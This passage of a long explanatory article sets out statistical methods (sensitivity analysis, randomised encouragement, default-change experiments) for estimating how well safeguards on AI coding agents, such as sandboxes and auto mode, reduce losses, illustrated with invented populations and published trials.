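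It also doesn't cover distortion from flagging, which could produce the same gap with no hidden difference between users. Grading errors are a separate problem. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) shows that they can explain a result away even when they are weaker than a confounder would have to be. This is because a confounder has to be related to both the mode and the harm, while a biased grader affects the recorded harm directly. A grader that was 2.6 times as likely to record unintended harm under manual approval, when the truth was the same, could be enough to explain the result. This might happen if the grader often labeled actions as unintended when users had knowingly approved them.

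An unmeasured confounder can also be weaker and still explain away an estimated effect if it acts each time people make a choice. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) gives a simulated example with a risk ratio of 1.73. A confounder acting once would need associations of 2.85 to explain it away, but one acting at two points in time would need only 1.96 at each. People can reconsider a safeguard every month, so the bias from a fairly weak tendency to turn it on before dangerous work could add up.

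E-values are least helpful when the estimate shows no effect. The adjusted comparison in the invented population has a ratio of 24 ÷ 23.1 = 1.04, while the true ratio is 0.6, so hidden differences are disguising a 40% reduction. To judge whether this is plausible, an analyst can use a characteristic she has measured as a benchmark. Live access was 2.25 times as common among adopters and multiplied non-adopters' losses by seven. The formula behind the E-value gives the most that a factor of this strength could distort a risk ratio:

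(2.25 × 7) ÷ (2.25 + 7 − 1) = 1.9

A factor of about 1.7 is enough to turn 0.6 into 1.04, so one more hidden trait as strong as live access could make a useful safeguard appear to have no effect.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can also calculate the range of effects consistent with the records without assuming anything about why people adopt. Adopters in the invented population have 24 losses per 1,000. Without the safeguard, they could have had anywhere from 0 to 1,000 per 1,000, so its effect on them is between +24 and −976. The average effect across the whole population is between −206 and +794. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, worst-case bounds on the average effect are always 1,000 per 1,000 apart and include zero.

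She can narrow these bounds by adding assumptions that she can defend. Suppose laboratory tests show that the safeguard prevents 60% of losses when behaviour stays the same, and she assumes that any change in behaviour adds losses. Adopters would then have had at most 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60 losses without it, so it prevents at most 36. If she also assumes that adopters were at least as risky as non-adopters, which their records before adoption support, they would have had at least 13.75 losses without it. The effect is now between −36 and +10.25. This range includes the true effect of −16, but it also includes zero, and a narrower range would depend more on her assumptions.

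### An adjusted comparison tested against a randomised trial

Researchers can occasionally check an adjusted comparison against a randomised trial of the same programme. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif did this at the University of Illinois. They invited 12,459 employees to join a study of a wellness programme, and 4,834 agreed. They gave a random 3,300 of these employees access to the programme, and the other 1,534 had no access. The programme offered health screening, an online health questionnaire and activities such as classes on chronic disease. Of those with access, 56% completed both the screening and the questionnaire.

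These participants already differed from the other people with access. In the 13 months before the study, they had spent $115 less a month on medical care, and the average was $479. They had also visited the campus gym more often and were more likely to have entered local running events.

The researchers then analysed the data in two ways. First, they compared participants with non-participants among people who had access, as an analyst with only observational records would. An algorithm chose which differences to adjust for from a long list, including earlier medical spending and survey answers about health. Second, they used the random assignment to estimate the programme's effect on participants.

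| First-year outcome | Adjusted comparison (standard error) | Randomised estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$104 (62) | +$52 (59) |
| Entered the 2017 running events | +2.4 percentage points (0.6) | −1.1 (1.1) |
| Campus gym visits per year | +2.2 (0.4) | +0.8 (0.7) |
| Left the job | −6.3 percentage points (1.1) | −2.3 (1.7) |

The trial found no significant effect on spending, exercise or staff retention, although the adjusted figures suggest that the programme improves all three. The apparent saving was $137 a month before adjustment, and adjusting for the long list of characteristics removed only about a quarter of it.

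Jones and colleagues point out that the spending estimate of −$104 lies outside the 99% confidence interval of the randomised estimate, but it is only just outside and has a large standard error, which makes the result less decisive. The result for running events is stronger evidence, because both estimates are more precise and they differ by several times the adjusted estimate's standard error.

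Selection also doesn't fully explain why the trial disagrees with earlier research on wellness programmes. The trial's confidence intervals rule out 84% of 112 earlier estimates, including 21 of the 22 from randomised trials. Jones and colleagues suggest that publication bias may be partly responsible, since studies that found significant savings seem to have been more likely to be published.

The Illinois researchers had richer data than most agent telemetry provides, including a health survey taken before the programme began. They conclude that during the programme year, participants were still healthier than their records would predict. Nobody can tell from earlier spending who will fall ill next month and skip the screening, or from an agent user's history that she is about to start work on a production database.

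## Randomly encouraging users to turn a safeguard on

Random assignment balances two groups even on traits that nobody has measured, but a company often can't dictate which users have a safeguard, such as a sandbox. People who want a sandbox may object if the company withholds it, and people whose tools break inside one may switch it off or stop using the agent. An encouragement design avoids these problems by randomising a nudge, such as a prompt to turn the safeguard on, and leaving the choice to the user.

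The research organisation METR (2026) had trouble with direct assignment when it studied how AI affects programmers' speed. From August 2025 it paid 57 open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

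AI probably helps less on the tasks that remained. METR estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for developers from an earlier study (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more), and it considers these figures likely lower bounds on the time saved. Assigning AI by developer rather than by task would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but METR expects it would discourage even more people from taking part.

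A trial of safeguards could fail in the same way. If a company asked for volunteers and told them that half would have to work without checkpoints, people about to start a risky migration might well decline. The trial would then miss the work where checkpoints matter most.

Withholding protection can also be unethical. In *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) explain that evidence of the vaccine's benefits in some groups made it hard to justify withholding it from others. Angrist and Imbens consider randomised encouragement attractive because researchers don't have to deny treatment to anyone eligible.

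### How the experiment works

The company chooses a nudge that should change adoption and nothing else, such as a one-click switch at the start of a session. It then picks at random which users will see it. Each user should stay in the same group throughout the experiment. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes how Facebook's software does this by calculating the group from the user's ID.

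Users in both groups can still turn the safeguard on or off. The company records who has it on and counts losses in both groups over the same period. The analyst compares everyone in the prompted group, including people who ignored the prompt, with everyone in the other group, including people who turned the safeguard on without a prompt. Users who stopped using the product also stay in their original groups, so the analyst needs some way to find out whether they had losses.

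In the invented population, suppose that a prompt raises take-up from 20% to 35% and that all the new adopters are passive users.

| Invented group | Have the safeguard on | Losses per 1,000 with it on | Losses per 1,000 with it off | Losses per 1,000 of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not prompted | 20% | 24 | 13.75 | 15.8 |
| Prompted | 35% | 15.9 | 14.6 | 15.05 |

The intention-to-treat effect, shown in the last column, is −0.75 per 1,000. The company needs this figure if it only wants to know whether to show everyone the prompt.

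Comparing adopters with non-adopters is still misleading, even within the prompted or unprompted group. Comparing prompted users who adopted the safeguard with unprompted users who didn't is also misleading, and makes the safeguard appear to add about two losses per 1,000.

### From the effect of the prompt to the effect of the safeguard

In this experiment, the compliers are the 15% of users who turn the safeguard on only if they see the prompt. The always-takers are the same 20% as before. Everyone else counts as a never-taker, including the 50% of users who ignore the prompt but would keep the safeguard if it were on by default.

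The intention-to-treat effect is an average of the prompt's effects on these groups, weighted by their shares:

intention-to-treat effect = always-takers' share × prompt's effect on them + never-takers' share × prompt's effect on them + compliers' share × prompt's effect on them

The prompt doesn't change whether always-takers or never-takers have the safeguard. If it doesn't affect their losses in any other way, the first two terms are zero. For compliers, the prompt's effect is the effect of having the safeguard, so:

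intention-to-treat effect = compliers' share × complier effect

The compliers' share is easy to calculate. The prompted users with the safeguard on are always-takers and compliers, who together make up 35% of the group. The unprompted users with it on are always-takers only, or 20%. The difference is the compliers' share, 15%, and dividing by it gives the complier effect:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ rise in take-up = −0.75 ÷ 0.15 = −5

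Statisticians call this the Wald ratio. To also adjust for users' characteristics, they commonly use two-stage least squares, which predicts adoption from the nudge and then estimates how losses vary with predicted adoption.

*Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) lists three conditions that a nudge must meet. It has to influence people's choices, be unrelated to their hidden traits, and affect the outcome only through those choices. The take-up figures show whether the prompt influenced choices, and randomisation makes it unrelated to hidden traits. Randomisation doesn't guarantee the third condition, which is called the exclusion restriction. The derivation also requires monotonicity, which means that the prompt doesn't cause anyone to go without the safeguard.

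Prompting users in one group must also not affect users in the other. This condition could easily fail within a team, since Murphy-Hill et al. found that colleagues' use was the strongest predictor of who tried a new agent. If a prompted engineer persuades her unprompted colleague to turn on a sandbox, the difference in take-up between the groups shrinks, and any losses the colleague avoids are counted in the unprompted group. Assigning everyone on a team to the same group mostly solves this problem, but usually requires more users because people on a team resemble one another.

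### When the prompt itself changes behaviour

A study of flu vaccine reminders shows how the exclusion restriction can fail. Between 1978 and 1980, a clinic in Indiana randomly chose which doctors would receive a computer-generated reminder when an eligible patient had an appointment. Hirano and colleagues reanalysed data on 2,893 patients from 1980. The reminders raised vaccination from 19.0% to 30.7%. That winter, 7.8% of the reminded doctors' patients went into hospital with respiratory problems, compared with 9.2% of the other doctors' patients.

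Vaccinated and unvaccinated patients had almost the same hospitalisation rates, 8.4% and 8.5%. The vaccinated patients were older and more of them had chronic lung disease, so the similar rates don't show that the vaccine had no effect.

McDonald and colleagues, who ran the original trial, thought the difference between the doctors' patients was most likely due to greater use of the vaccine. If that was the only reason, the Wald ratio implies that vaccination reduced compliers' risk of hospitalisation by about 12 percentage points. Hirano and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for age and lung disease, and estimated a fall from 12.1% to 3.9%.

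But a reminder could also have helped patients who would have had the vaccine anyway. Their doctors might have vaccinated them earlier, given them other treatment or advised them on how to avoid infection. When Hirano and colleagues allowed for this possibility, the estimated reduction among compliers fell to 3.7 points (standard deviation 7.8). Among always-takers it was 5.3 points (standard deviation 3.2), although the reminders didn't change whether these patients were vaccinated.

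These estimates are imprecise and depend heavily on the model. They make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the vaccine, though they don't prove that the reminders had a direct effect. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016), another reanalysis, estimated that the reminder lowered compliers' chance of hospitalisation by 1.8%, which was not statistically significant.

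A safeguard prompt has the same weakness if it contains a warning. A user who reads that an agent recently deleted someone's database may decline the sandbox but start checking commands more carefully. If this extra care prevents 0.3 losses per 1,000 users in the invented population, the difference between the groups grows from 0.75 to 1.05 and the estimated complier effect changes from −5 to −7. Even a small direct effect matters because the analyst divides it by 0.15, which makes it nearly seven times as large.

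The company can test for a direct effect by randomising the parts of the prompt separately. Bakshy and colleagues recommend breaking up a large change in this way to find out which part affects behaviour. During the 2012 US presidential election, for example, Facebook varied both whether users saw a banner encouraging them to vote and whether they could see stories about friends who had voted. For a safeguard, the company could vary the warning and the one-click switch:

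| Invented group | Take-up | Losses per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 20% | 15.80 |
| Warning only | 20% | 15.50 |
| Switch only | 30% | 15.30 |
| Warning and switch | 35% | 14.75 |

The warning alone reduces losses without changing take-up, so it must affect losses directly. Comparing "switch only" with "no prompt" gives −0.5 ÷ 0.10 = −5, the correct answer. Comparing "warning and switch" with "warning only" also gives −5 because both groups saw the warning, provided its direct effect is the same with and without the switch. In practice, the warning alone would also lead some people to turn the safeguard on from the settings page, so the analyst couldn't attribute the whole fall in losses to greater care.

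An experiment would need about 2.7 million users per group to have a good chance of detecting a direct effect of 0.3 losses per 1,000. It is more practical to check whether the warning changes common behaviour, such as how often people reject commands or how long they spend on approval prompts. The analyst should compare all users in each group. Comparing only those who left the safeguard off would bring selection back, because the compliers would be missing from the prompted group.

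She could also show the warning to a random half of the users who already had the safeguard on. Their take-up can't rise, so any improvement in their behaviour would come directly from the warning. A plain switch is the better nudge for measuring the safeguard's effect, unless too few people would turn the safeguard on without a warning.

### Which changes in behaviour count

Risk compensation doesn't violate the exclusion restriction if it results from adopting the safeguard. If users stop reading commands because they turned on a sandbox, that is part of the sandbox's effect, and the complier effect of −5 includes it.

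The Wald ratio can be biased if the prompt changes a user's behaviour without leading her to adopt the sandbox. For example, a prompt that advertises fewer interruptions might remind her how much she dislikes approving commands. She may decline the sandbox but pre-approve a broad set of commands. Her additional losses are counted as an effect of the sandbox even though she never used it, so the Wald ratio understates the sandbox's benefit.

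One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the user would still have loosened her approvals if she had seen the prompt but been unable to turn the safeguard on. If so, the prompt was responsible. Telemetry can help if she loosened them before turning the safeguard on, because that change can't be a response to having it. A later change could have either cause.

A prompt for one safeguard can also lead people to choose a different one. Bai, Huang and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Sharp Testable Implications of Encouragement Designs*, discuss an experiment that offered families places in Head Start, an American preschool programme. They note that an offer might make parents more aware of the benefits of preschool and lead them to enrol their children in a different one. Similarly, a prompt to turn on a sandbox might lead some people to turn on checkpoints instead, and the analyst would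 wrongly attribute the checkpoints' benefit to the sandbox. Analysts should therefore record changes to every safeguard, including those the prompt doesn't mention.

Users who respond to encouragement by turning on the same safeguard may be switching from different alternatives. Head Start drew some children from home care and others from other preschools, so its estimated effect combined two comparisons. A prompt to try Claude Code's auto mode could attract some users from bypass mode, who would probably become safer, and others from careful manual approval, who might not. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if auto mode helped one group and harmed the other. Randomising separately among users of each mode, or at least reporting results by users' previous mode, would reveal this.

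The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines take-up. If only people who kept the sandbox on for 30 days count as adopters, someone who used it for a week does not, although it may have prevented a loss in that week. Suppose the prompt raises the share of people who ever use the sandbox by 15 points, but the share who keep it on for 30 days by only 10. Dividing the 0.75 fall in losses by 0.10 gives −7.5, because the analyst credits the long-term users with losses prevented among people who stopped sooner. Counting everyone who ever turned it on avoids this error, but the estimate then describes the effect of starting to use the sandbox, including for people who later stop.

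### Prompts that put people off

Monotonicity was plausible in the influenza study, since a doctor who planned to vaccinate a patient is unlikely to change his mind because of a reminder. It is less certain for software. A user who sees the same prompt every morning may get annoyed and turn the safeguard off, or refuse one she would otherwise have adopted, which would make her what statisticians call a defier.

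Even a few defiers can distort the estimate if switching the safeguard off greatly increases their losses. Suppose 3% of the invented users are always-takers who would respond to the prompt by switching the safeguard off, while 18% of users would turn it on. Take-up still rises by 15 points. The new adopters avoid 0.9 losses per 1,000 of all users, but the defiers suffer 0.48 more, so total losses fall by only 0.42 and the Wald ratio is −2.8. If 7% switched the safeguard off and 22% turned it on, losses would rise slightly. The safeguard would then appear useless or harmful, even though it reduces risk for everyone who has it.

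The two take-up rates can't rule this out. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Identification under Imperfect Compliance via Cross-World Correlation Restriction*, show that the share of defiers depends on the correlation between what users would do with the prompt and what they would do without it:

defiers' share = take-up without the prompt × (1 − take-up with the prompt) − correlation × γ

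Here γ is the product of the standard deviations of the two choices, which is about 0.19 for take-up rates of 20% and 35%. If the two choices were unrelated, 13% of users would be defiers. There are no defiers only if the correlation between the choices is 0.68, the highest value these rates allow. The correlation is probably positive, because people who care about safety tend to have safeguards on whether or not anyone prompts them, but that still leaves a wide range. Tian and colleagues propose choosing a plausible range for the correlation and reporting all the complier effects consistent with that range.

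Telemetry shows who had the safeguard on before the experiment, which helps an analyst check for defiers, the users who would have the safeguard on without the prompt but off with it. If users who already had it on switch it off more often in the prompted group than in the unprompted group, the prompt is causing some of them to do so. The analyst can also compare take-up between the two groups within each type of user. Lower take-up among prompted experienced engineers, for example, would be evidence of defiers even if the prompt raised take-up overall.

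The company can prevent most of the problem by showing the prompt only once, and only to people who have the safeguard off. The prompt might still irritate some of them into refusing a safeguard they would have adopted later, but this is probably rare if the prompt is easy to dismiss.

### Describing the compliers

The analyst can't list the compliers, but she can work out what they are like on average. She needs only the take-up rates for users with and without a given characteristic, measured before the experiment:

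share of compliers with the characteristic = share of all users with it × (rise in take-up among them ÷ overall rise in take-up)

The next table continues the earlier example in which 25% of users gave their agents access to a live system. It adds hypothetical take-up rates for users who get the prompt.

| Invented group | Share of users | Take-up without the prompt | Take-up with the prompt | Rise |
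|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | 25% | 36% | 42% | 6 points |
| No live access | 75% | 14.7% | 32.7% | 18 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The share of compliers with live access is 0.25 × 6 ÷ 15 = 10%, compared with 25% of all users and 45% of always-takers. So the prompt mainly persuaded people whose agents could do less damage.

The analyst can also recover the compliers' loss rates. In the unprompted group, compliers and never-takers have the safeguard off, and together they have 11 losses for every 1,000 users in the group. In the prompted group, only never-takers have it off, and they have 9.5. The difference of 1.5 comes from compliers, who make up 15% of users, so their rate without the safeguard is 10 losses per 1,000 compliers. The same calculation for people with the safeguard on gives compliers a rate of 5 per 1,000.

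Reporting both rates is more informative than reporting only the difference. Here, the safeguard halves losses among people who were already fairly safe. A manager can't assume that requiring it for production engineers would also prevent five losses per 1,000 people, because their risk is higher and their work is different.

The analyst could estimate a separate complier effect for users with live access and give it more weight when advising that manager. But take-up rose by only six points among these users, so the estimate would be very imprecise, and it would still provide no information about engineers who refused the safeguard.

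### How many users the experiment needs

Encouragement experiments need far more users than ordinary trials because most people ignore the nudge. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For losses that happen to a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the approximate number of users required in each group is:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

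In the invented population, the rates are 15.8 and 15.05 per 1,000, so the company needs about 424,000 users per group. If it could identify the passive users and assign the safeguard to them directly, it would need only about 4,700 per group.

| Invented rise in take-up | Fall in losses per 1,000 users | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 0.375 | 1.7 million |
| 15 points | 0.75 | 424,000 |
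| 30 points | 1.5 | 103,000 |

If encouragement raises take-up by half as much, the difference in outcomes between the groups also halves, and the study needs roughly four times as many users. Small rises may well be common. In a Finnish trial, *Information nudges for influenza vaccination*, the most effective reminder letter in one region raised vaccination by 7.8 percentage points, from 34.0% to 41.8%. A prompt inside a product could have a larger or smaller effect than a letter.

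Even with 848,000 users, the estimate would be imprecise. If the estimated complier effect were exactly −5 losses per 1,000 compliers, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −8.5 to −1.5. The company could be fairly confident that the safeguard helps, but wouldn't know whether it prevents two losses per 1,000 compliers or eight.

The simplest way to reduce the number of users needed is to leave out people who already have the safeguard on before the experiment, because the prompt can't persuade them and their losses only add noise. In the invented population, this cuts the number to about 234,000 per group. The experiment should also leave out users whose administrator controls the setting, for the same reason.

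Tracking losses over six months would also reduce the required sample from 424,000 to around 70,000 users per group, if the monthly rates and the gap in take-up stayed the same. But the gap may shrink as unprompted users discover the safeguard.

A third option is to try several prompts and show the more effective ones to more people. Chandak and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses nudges during an experiment to make the final estimate as precise as possible. Their method assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the treatment works equally well whichever nudge persuades them to take it. Zhao and colleagues make a similar assumption in their work on online services. This assumption would be risky for safeguards, because each prompt has its own compliers. If the most persuasive prompt appeals mainly to beginners with little to lose, an algorithm that favours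 it will give a more precise estimate, but mainly of the effect on users for whom the safeguard matters less.

### The GitHub Copilot trials

Three trials of GitHub Copilot show how slowly people may respond to an invitation. At the time, Copilot suggested code as programmers typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave a random group of developers access before the others, and the researchers used this assignment as an instrument for Copilot use.

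Microsoft emailed invitations to about half of its 1,746 participants in September 2022. Only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails the following February raised this to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the experiment in early May because other developers were asking for access. The two groups' take-up therefore differed substantially for only about two months. To make better use of the data, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to periods when the gap was larger.

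At Accenture, take-up rose faster and levelled off at around 60%. The company trained the invited developers and asked managers to encourage them to use Copilot. This probably helped raise take-up but also makes the exclusion restriction less plausible, since a manager's attention could affect how much someone produces. Training would be an even bigger problem in a safeguard experiment. A session on how to use a sandbox would almost certainly explain what agents can destroy, which might make people more careful even if they never turned the sandbox on.

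Across the three companies, Cui and colleagues estimated that using Copilot increased the number of pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. They also estimated the effect without the random assignment, by comparing changes in output between developers who had adopted Copilot and those who had not.

| Company | Change in pull requests, from adopters' own choices (standard error) | Change in pull requests, from random assignment (standard error) |
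|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +7.6% (2.5) | +27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | +52.7% (9.5) | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Electronics manufacturer | +1.7% (2.5) | +54.0% (42.6) |

The comparison based on developers' own choices gives a lower estimate than the randomised one at two companies and a higher estimate at the third. The randomised estimates are too imprecise to establish that selection caused these gaps. If it did, it biased the comparison in different directions at different companies, so an analyst could not apply one company's correction to another.

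The Copilot trials were closer to ordinary trials than a trial of safeguard prompts would be, because the companies could withhold access. Only 0.5% of Microsoft's uninvited developers adopted Copilot early in the experiment. With so few always-takers, nearly every adopter in the invited group was a complier, so the complier effect was almost the same as the effect on adopters. When a safeguard is available to everyone, people who turned it on before the experiment would have it in both groups, so the experiment would not measure its effect on them.

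## Changing the default

Turning the safeguard on by default reaches users who wouldn't read a prompt or act on it. They get the safeguard unless they refuse it, and many people never open the settings. In the invented population, a prompt persuaded 15% of users to adopt the safeguard. A default would reach all the passive users, who make up 65% of the population.

A company can randomise a default, just as it can randomise a prompt, by making the safeguard opt-in for one group and on by default for the other.

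### Recovering the losses of passive users

| Invented group | Have the safeguard on | Losses per 1,000 with it on | Losses per 1,000 with it off | Losses per 1,000 of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 20% | 24 | 13.75 | 15.8 |
| Default-on | 85% | 9.47 | 30 | 12.55 |

The new default prevents 3.25 losses per 1,000 users and raises take-up by 65 percentage points. Under the same assumptions as for a prompt, dividing −3.25 by 0.65 gives an effect of −5 losses per 1,000 compliers. Monotonicity is easier to accept for a default than for a prompt. A user would violate it only by turning the safeguard on when it is off by default and off when it is on by default, and few people would do that.

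The experiment also shows how many users of each kind there are. The 20% of users who have the safeguard on under opt-in are always-takers, and the 15% who have it off under default-on are never-takers. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of users, so the other 65% must be passive users.

The records don't identify passive users individually, but the analyst can work out their loss rates by subtraction. Under opt-in, the users with the safeguard off are passive users and never-takers. Together they have 0.80 × 13.75 = 11 losses for every 1,000 users in the group. Never-takers account for 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 of these, because the default-on group shows that they have 30 losses per 1,000 without the safeguard. The rest belong to passive users:

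passive users' losses without the safeguard = (0.80 × 13.75 − 0.15 × 30) ÷ 0.65 = 10

Under default-on, the users with the safeguard on are always-takers and passive users. The opt-in group shows that always-takers have 24 losses per 1,000 with it, so:

passive users' losses with the safeguard = (0.85 × 9.47 − 0.20 × 24) ÷ 0.65 = 5

The experiment still doesn't show how much the safeguard would help never-takers, but it does show that their losses are three times those of passive users when neither group has it. This comparison would be useful to a manager considering a compulsory safeguard.

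The naive comparison reverses when the default changes. Users with the safeguard have 10.25 more losses per 1,000 than users without it under opt-in, but 20.5 fewer under default-on. The safeguard works equally well in both groups, but under default-on the only people without it are never-takers, who have a high underlying risk. An analyst who tracked this comparison over time might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had gone from harmful to very effective.

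Because changing the default turns the safeguard on for so many users, the experiment needs only about 21,000 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, compared with 424,000 for the prompt. Leaving out users who already have the safeguard on would reduce the number to about 11,000. With 424,000 users per group, the 95% interval for the complier effect would run from about −5.8 to −4.2, compared with −8.5 to −1.5 for the prompt.

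### A trial of electricity prices

*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyses a trial that used this design to study electricity use. A public utility in Sacramento, California, wanted households to use less power between 4 and 7 p.m., when demand is highest. It tested two new tariffs in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Time-of-use pricing charged 27 cents per kilowatt-hour during those hours on every working day. Critical-peak pricing charged 75 cents, but only on 12 days each summer, which the utility announced at least a day ahead. At other times, both were slightly cheaper than the standard tariff, which charged about 9 cents for the first 700 kilowatt-hours a month and 18 cents after that.

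The utility assigned households to groups at random. It invited 9,190 households to join critical-peak pricing and 12,735 to join time-of-use pricing. It told another 846 households that it would enrol them in critical-peak pricing unless they refused, and told 2,407 the same about time-of-use pricing. A control group of 45,839 stayed on the standard tariff and heard nothing about the programme.

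The utility sent invited households two packs of information, hung notices on their doors and ran a telephone campaign for two months. Households in the default groups got only one pack and a reminder postcard. Even so, about 20% of invited households joined, while at least 96% of those in the default groups were still enrolled when the new prices began. The utility had expected only about half of the default groups to stay.

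The table shows how much less electricity households used between 4 and 7 p.m. on critical-peak days, when a typical household used about 2.5 kilowatts. Fowlie and colleagues use "active joiners" for households that would sign up if invited, and "passive consumers" for those that would neither sign up nor opt out. Passive consumers are like the passive users in the invented example, who had also ignored months of invitations.

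| | Critical-peak pricing | Time-of-use pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the start, if invited | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| Enrolled at the start, by default | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| Average reduction across all invited households, in kilowatts | 0.129 | 0.091 |
| Average reduction across all households in the default group | 0.305 | 0.130 |
| Reduction per active joiner (standard error) | 0.658 (0.051) | 0.480 (0.044) |
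| Reduction per passive consumer (standard error) | 0.242 (0.053) | 0.051 (0.027) |

The researchers estimated the response of active joiners by comparing electricity use in the invited and control groups and dividing the difference by the share of invited households who joined. For passive consumers, they compared the default group with the invited group and divided by the gap in enrolment. Under critical-peak pricing, that gap was 76 percentage points at the start and 71 at the end, and the difference in electricity use was 0.305 − 0.129 = 0.176 kilowatts. Passive consumers therefore saved about 0.24 kilowatts each, or 10% of their usual use, while active joiners saved 26%.

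People who choose something can respond very differently from people who get it by default. If the utility had tested only the invitations and assumed that everyone would respond like those who actively joined, it would have predicted that making critical-peak pricing the default would save 0.63 kilowatts per household, twice the true figure. For time-of-use pricing, the prediction would have been 3.6 times too high.

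The default was still the better policy for the utility. It produced more than twice the total saving of the critical-peak invitations because it enrolled many more people. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that extending the critical-peak default to all the utility's residential customers for ten years would bring a net benefit of $55.4 million, compared with $8.4 million for the invitations.

The utility, like the companies in the Copilot trials, could withhold the new option from its control group, which let the researchers measure the effect on active joiners. A company that already offers its safeguard to everyone cannot measure the effect this way.

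### Why people stay with a default

Fowlie and colleagues considered several reasons why so few households left the tariff they were given. Expected savings barely predicted who joined or left. Of the households that opted out of critical-peak pricing, 48% would have saved money on it without changing how they used electricity. If people had stayed only because switching was a nuisance, those with the most to gain should have been much more likely to switch.

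The researchers think that most households didn't examine the choice. This may have been reasonable, because critical-peak pricing would have changed 96% of households' bills by less than $10 a month if they had used electricity as before. The researchers can't rule out that customers also took the default as a recommendation from a utility they trusted.

Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2017) give further evidence of inattention in an earlier version of the paper. Before the trial, 54% of active joiners in the critical-peak groups and 52% of those who opted out had signed up for an online account that tracked their electricity use, compared with 42% of passive consumers. The researchers calculated the 42% by subtraction.

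Passive users of an agent have probably never considered a safeguard, let alone rejected it. But a sandbox that breaks a build is harder to ignore than a small change in a bill, so a company shouldn't assume that 96% of its users would keep one on. Reminders may also lead people to reconsider. Departures from the two default groups rose after the utility sent a letter saying the new prices were about to return, and by the end of the second summer enrolment had fallen to 89% and 93%.

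### Protection that users haven't noticed

A new electricity price changes a household's electricity use only if someone responds to it, which may be why passive consumers saved less. A sandbox, by contrast, can block a bad command even if the user doesn't know the sandbox exists. It may prevent more losses when users are unaware of it, because they have no reason to take more risks.

In the invented population, a default that nobody noticed would reduce passive users' losses from 10 to 4 per 1,000, an effect of −6. If the company told them about it, the effect would be −5. Both reductions are smaller than the −16 for people who chose the safeguard (always-takers), partly because always-takers have more losses to prevent and partly because they respond differently.

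The effect may also change as users discover the safeguard. In the electricity trial, passive consumers on critical-peak pricing saved 0.19 kilowatts in the first summer and 0.31 in the second, while active joiners' savings fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Fowlie and colleagues found that customers whose bills had jumped by at least 20% in the first year cut their use by more in the second, perhaps because they noticed the increase. Passive consumers on time-of-use pricing showed no such growth in savings, so a delayed response is not guaranteed.

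Some customers may never have understood the new prices. In a survey after the trial, about 60% of respondents from the default groups understood what they were paying, compared with 85% of respondents who had opted in. Only 26% of participants in the default groups and 36% in the opt-in groups answered the survey, so the true shares could be quite different.

Users who notice a safeguard may take more risks and so reduce its benefit, whereas electricity customers who notice a new price increase the benefit. In the invented population, riskier behaviour raises protected always-takers' losses by half, from 16 to 24 per 1,000. If passive users eventually responded just as strongly, their losses would rise from 4 to 6 per 1,000, and the effect of the default would shrink from −6 to −4. A one-month experiment could easily miss this change, so the company should keep both groups in place for several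 months and report the effect for each month.

Unawareness causes a different problem among new users. Some of them would have turned on the safeguard themselves, but it is already running and they may not realise it. Suppose nobody who keeps the safeguard in the default-on group knows about it. Always-takers then have 16 losses per 1,000 instead of 24, and passive users have 4. Across the whole group, losses are 5.5 per 1,000 lower than under opt-in. Dividing this difference by the 65-point rise in take-up gives −8.5, although the effect on passive users is only −6. The rest comes from always-takers, who have the safeguard under either default but behave differently when they didn't choose it.

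This violates the exclusion restriction. The problem mostly disappears if the company experiments on existing users and leaves out those who have already turned the safeguard on, because few of the remaining users are always-takers.

Fowlie and colleagues similarly had to assume that active joiners would respond equally whether they signed up or the utility enrolled them. They tested this on a separate group of households that had signed up for time-of-use pricing but would not get it until 2014. These households paid the standard price throughout the trial, yet during the critical hours they used 0.09 kilowatts less than they otherwise would have. If signing up itself caused this reduction, passive consumers' response to time-of-use pricing could be as high as 0.074 kilowatts rather than 0.051.

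Another explanation is that some of these households thought they were already paying the new prices. In the survey, they were much more likely than the control group to think so, and their savings fell by 59% in the second summer. People can evidently respond to a change that hasn't happened, just as a user might take more risks if they wrongly think a sandbox is running.

The electricity results are a better guide to safeguards that depend on the user's attention. Approval prompts protect only users who read them, so passive users who get manual approval by default may benefit much less than people who choose it.

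### Claude Code's new default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for many Claude Code users from 14 August. Whether a user's sessions changed depended on her plan and settings:

| Users | What changed on 14 August |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team subscribers who hadn't set a default mode | New sessions started in auto mode, and a notice in the product told them so |
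| Subscribers who had set a different default themselves | They kept it, but some might get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch |
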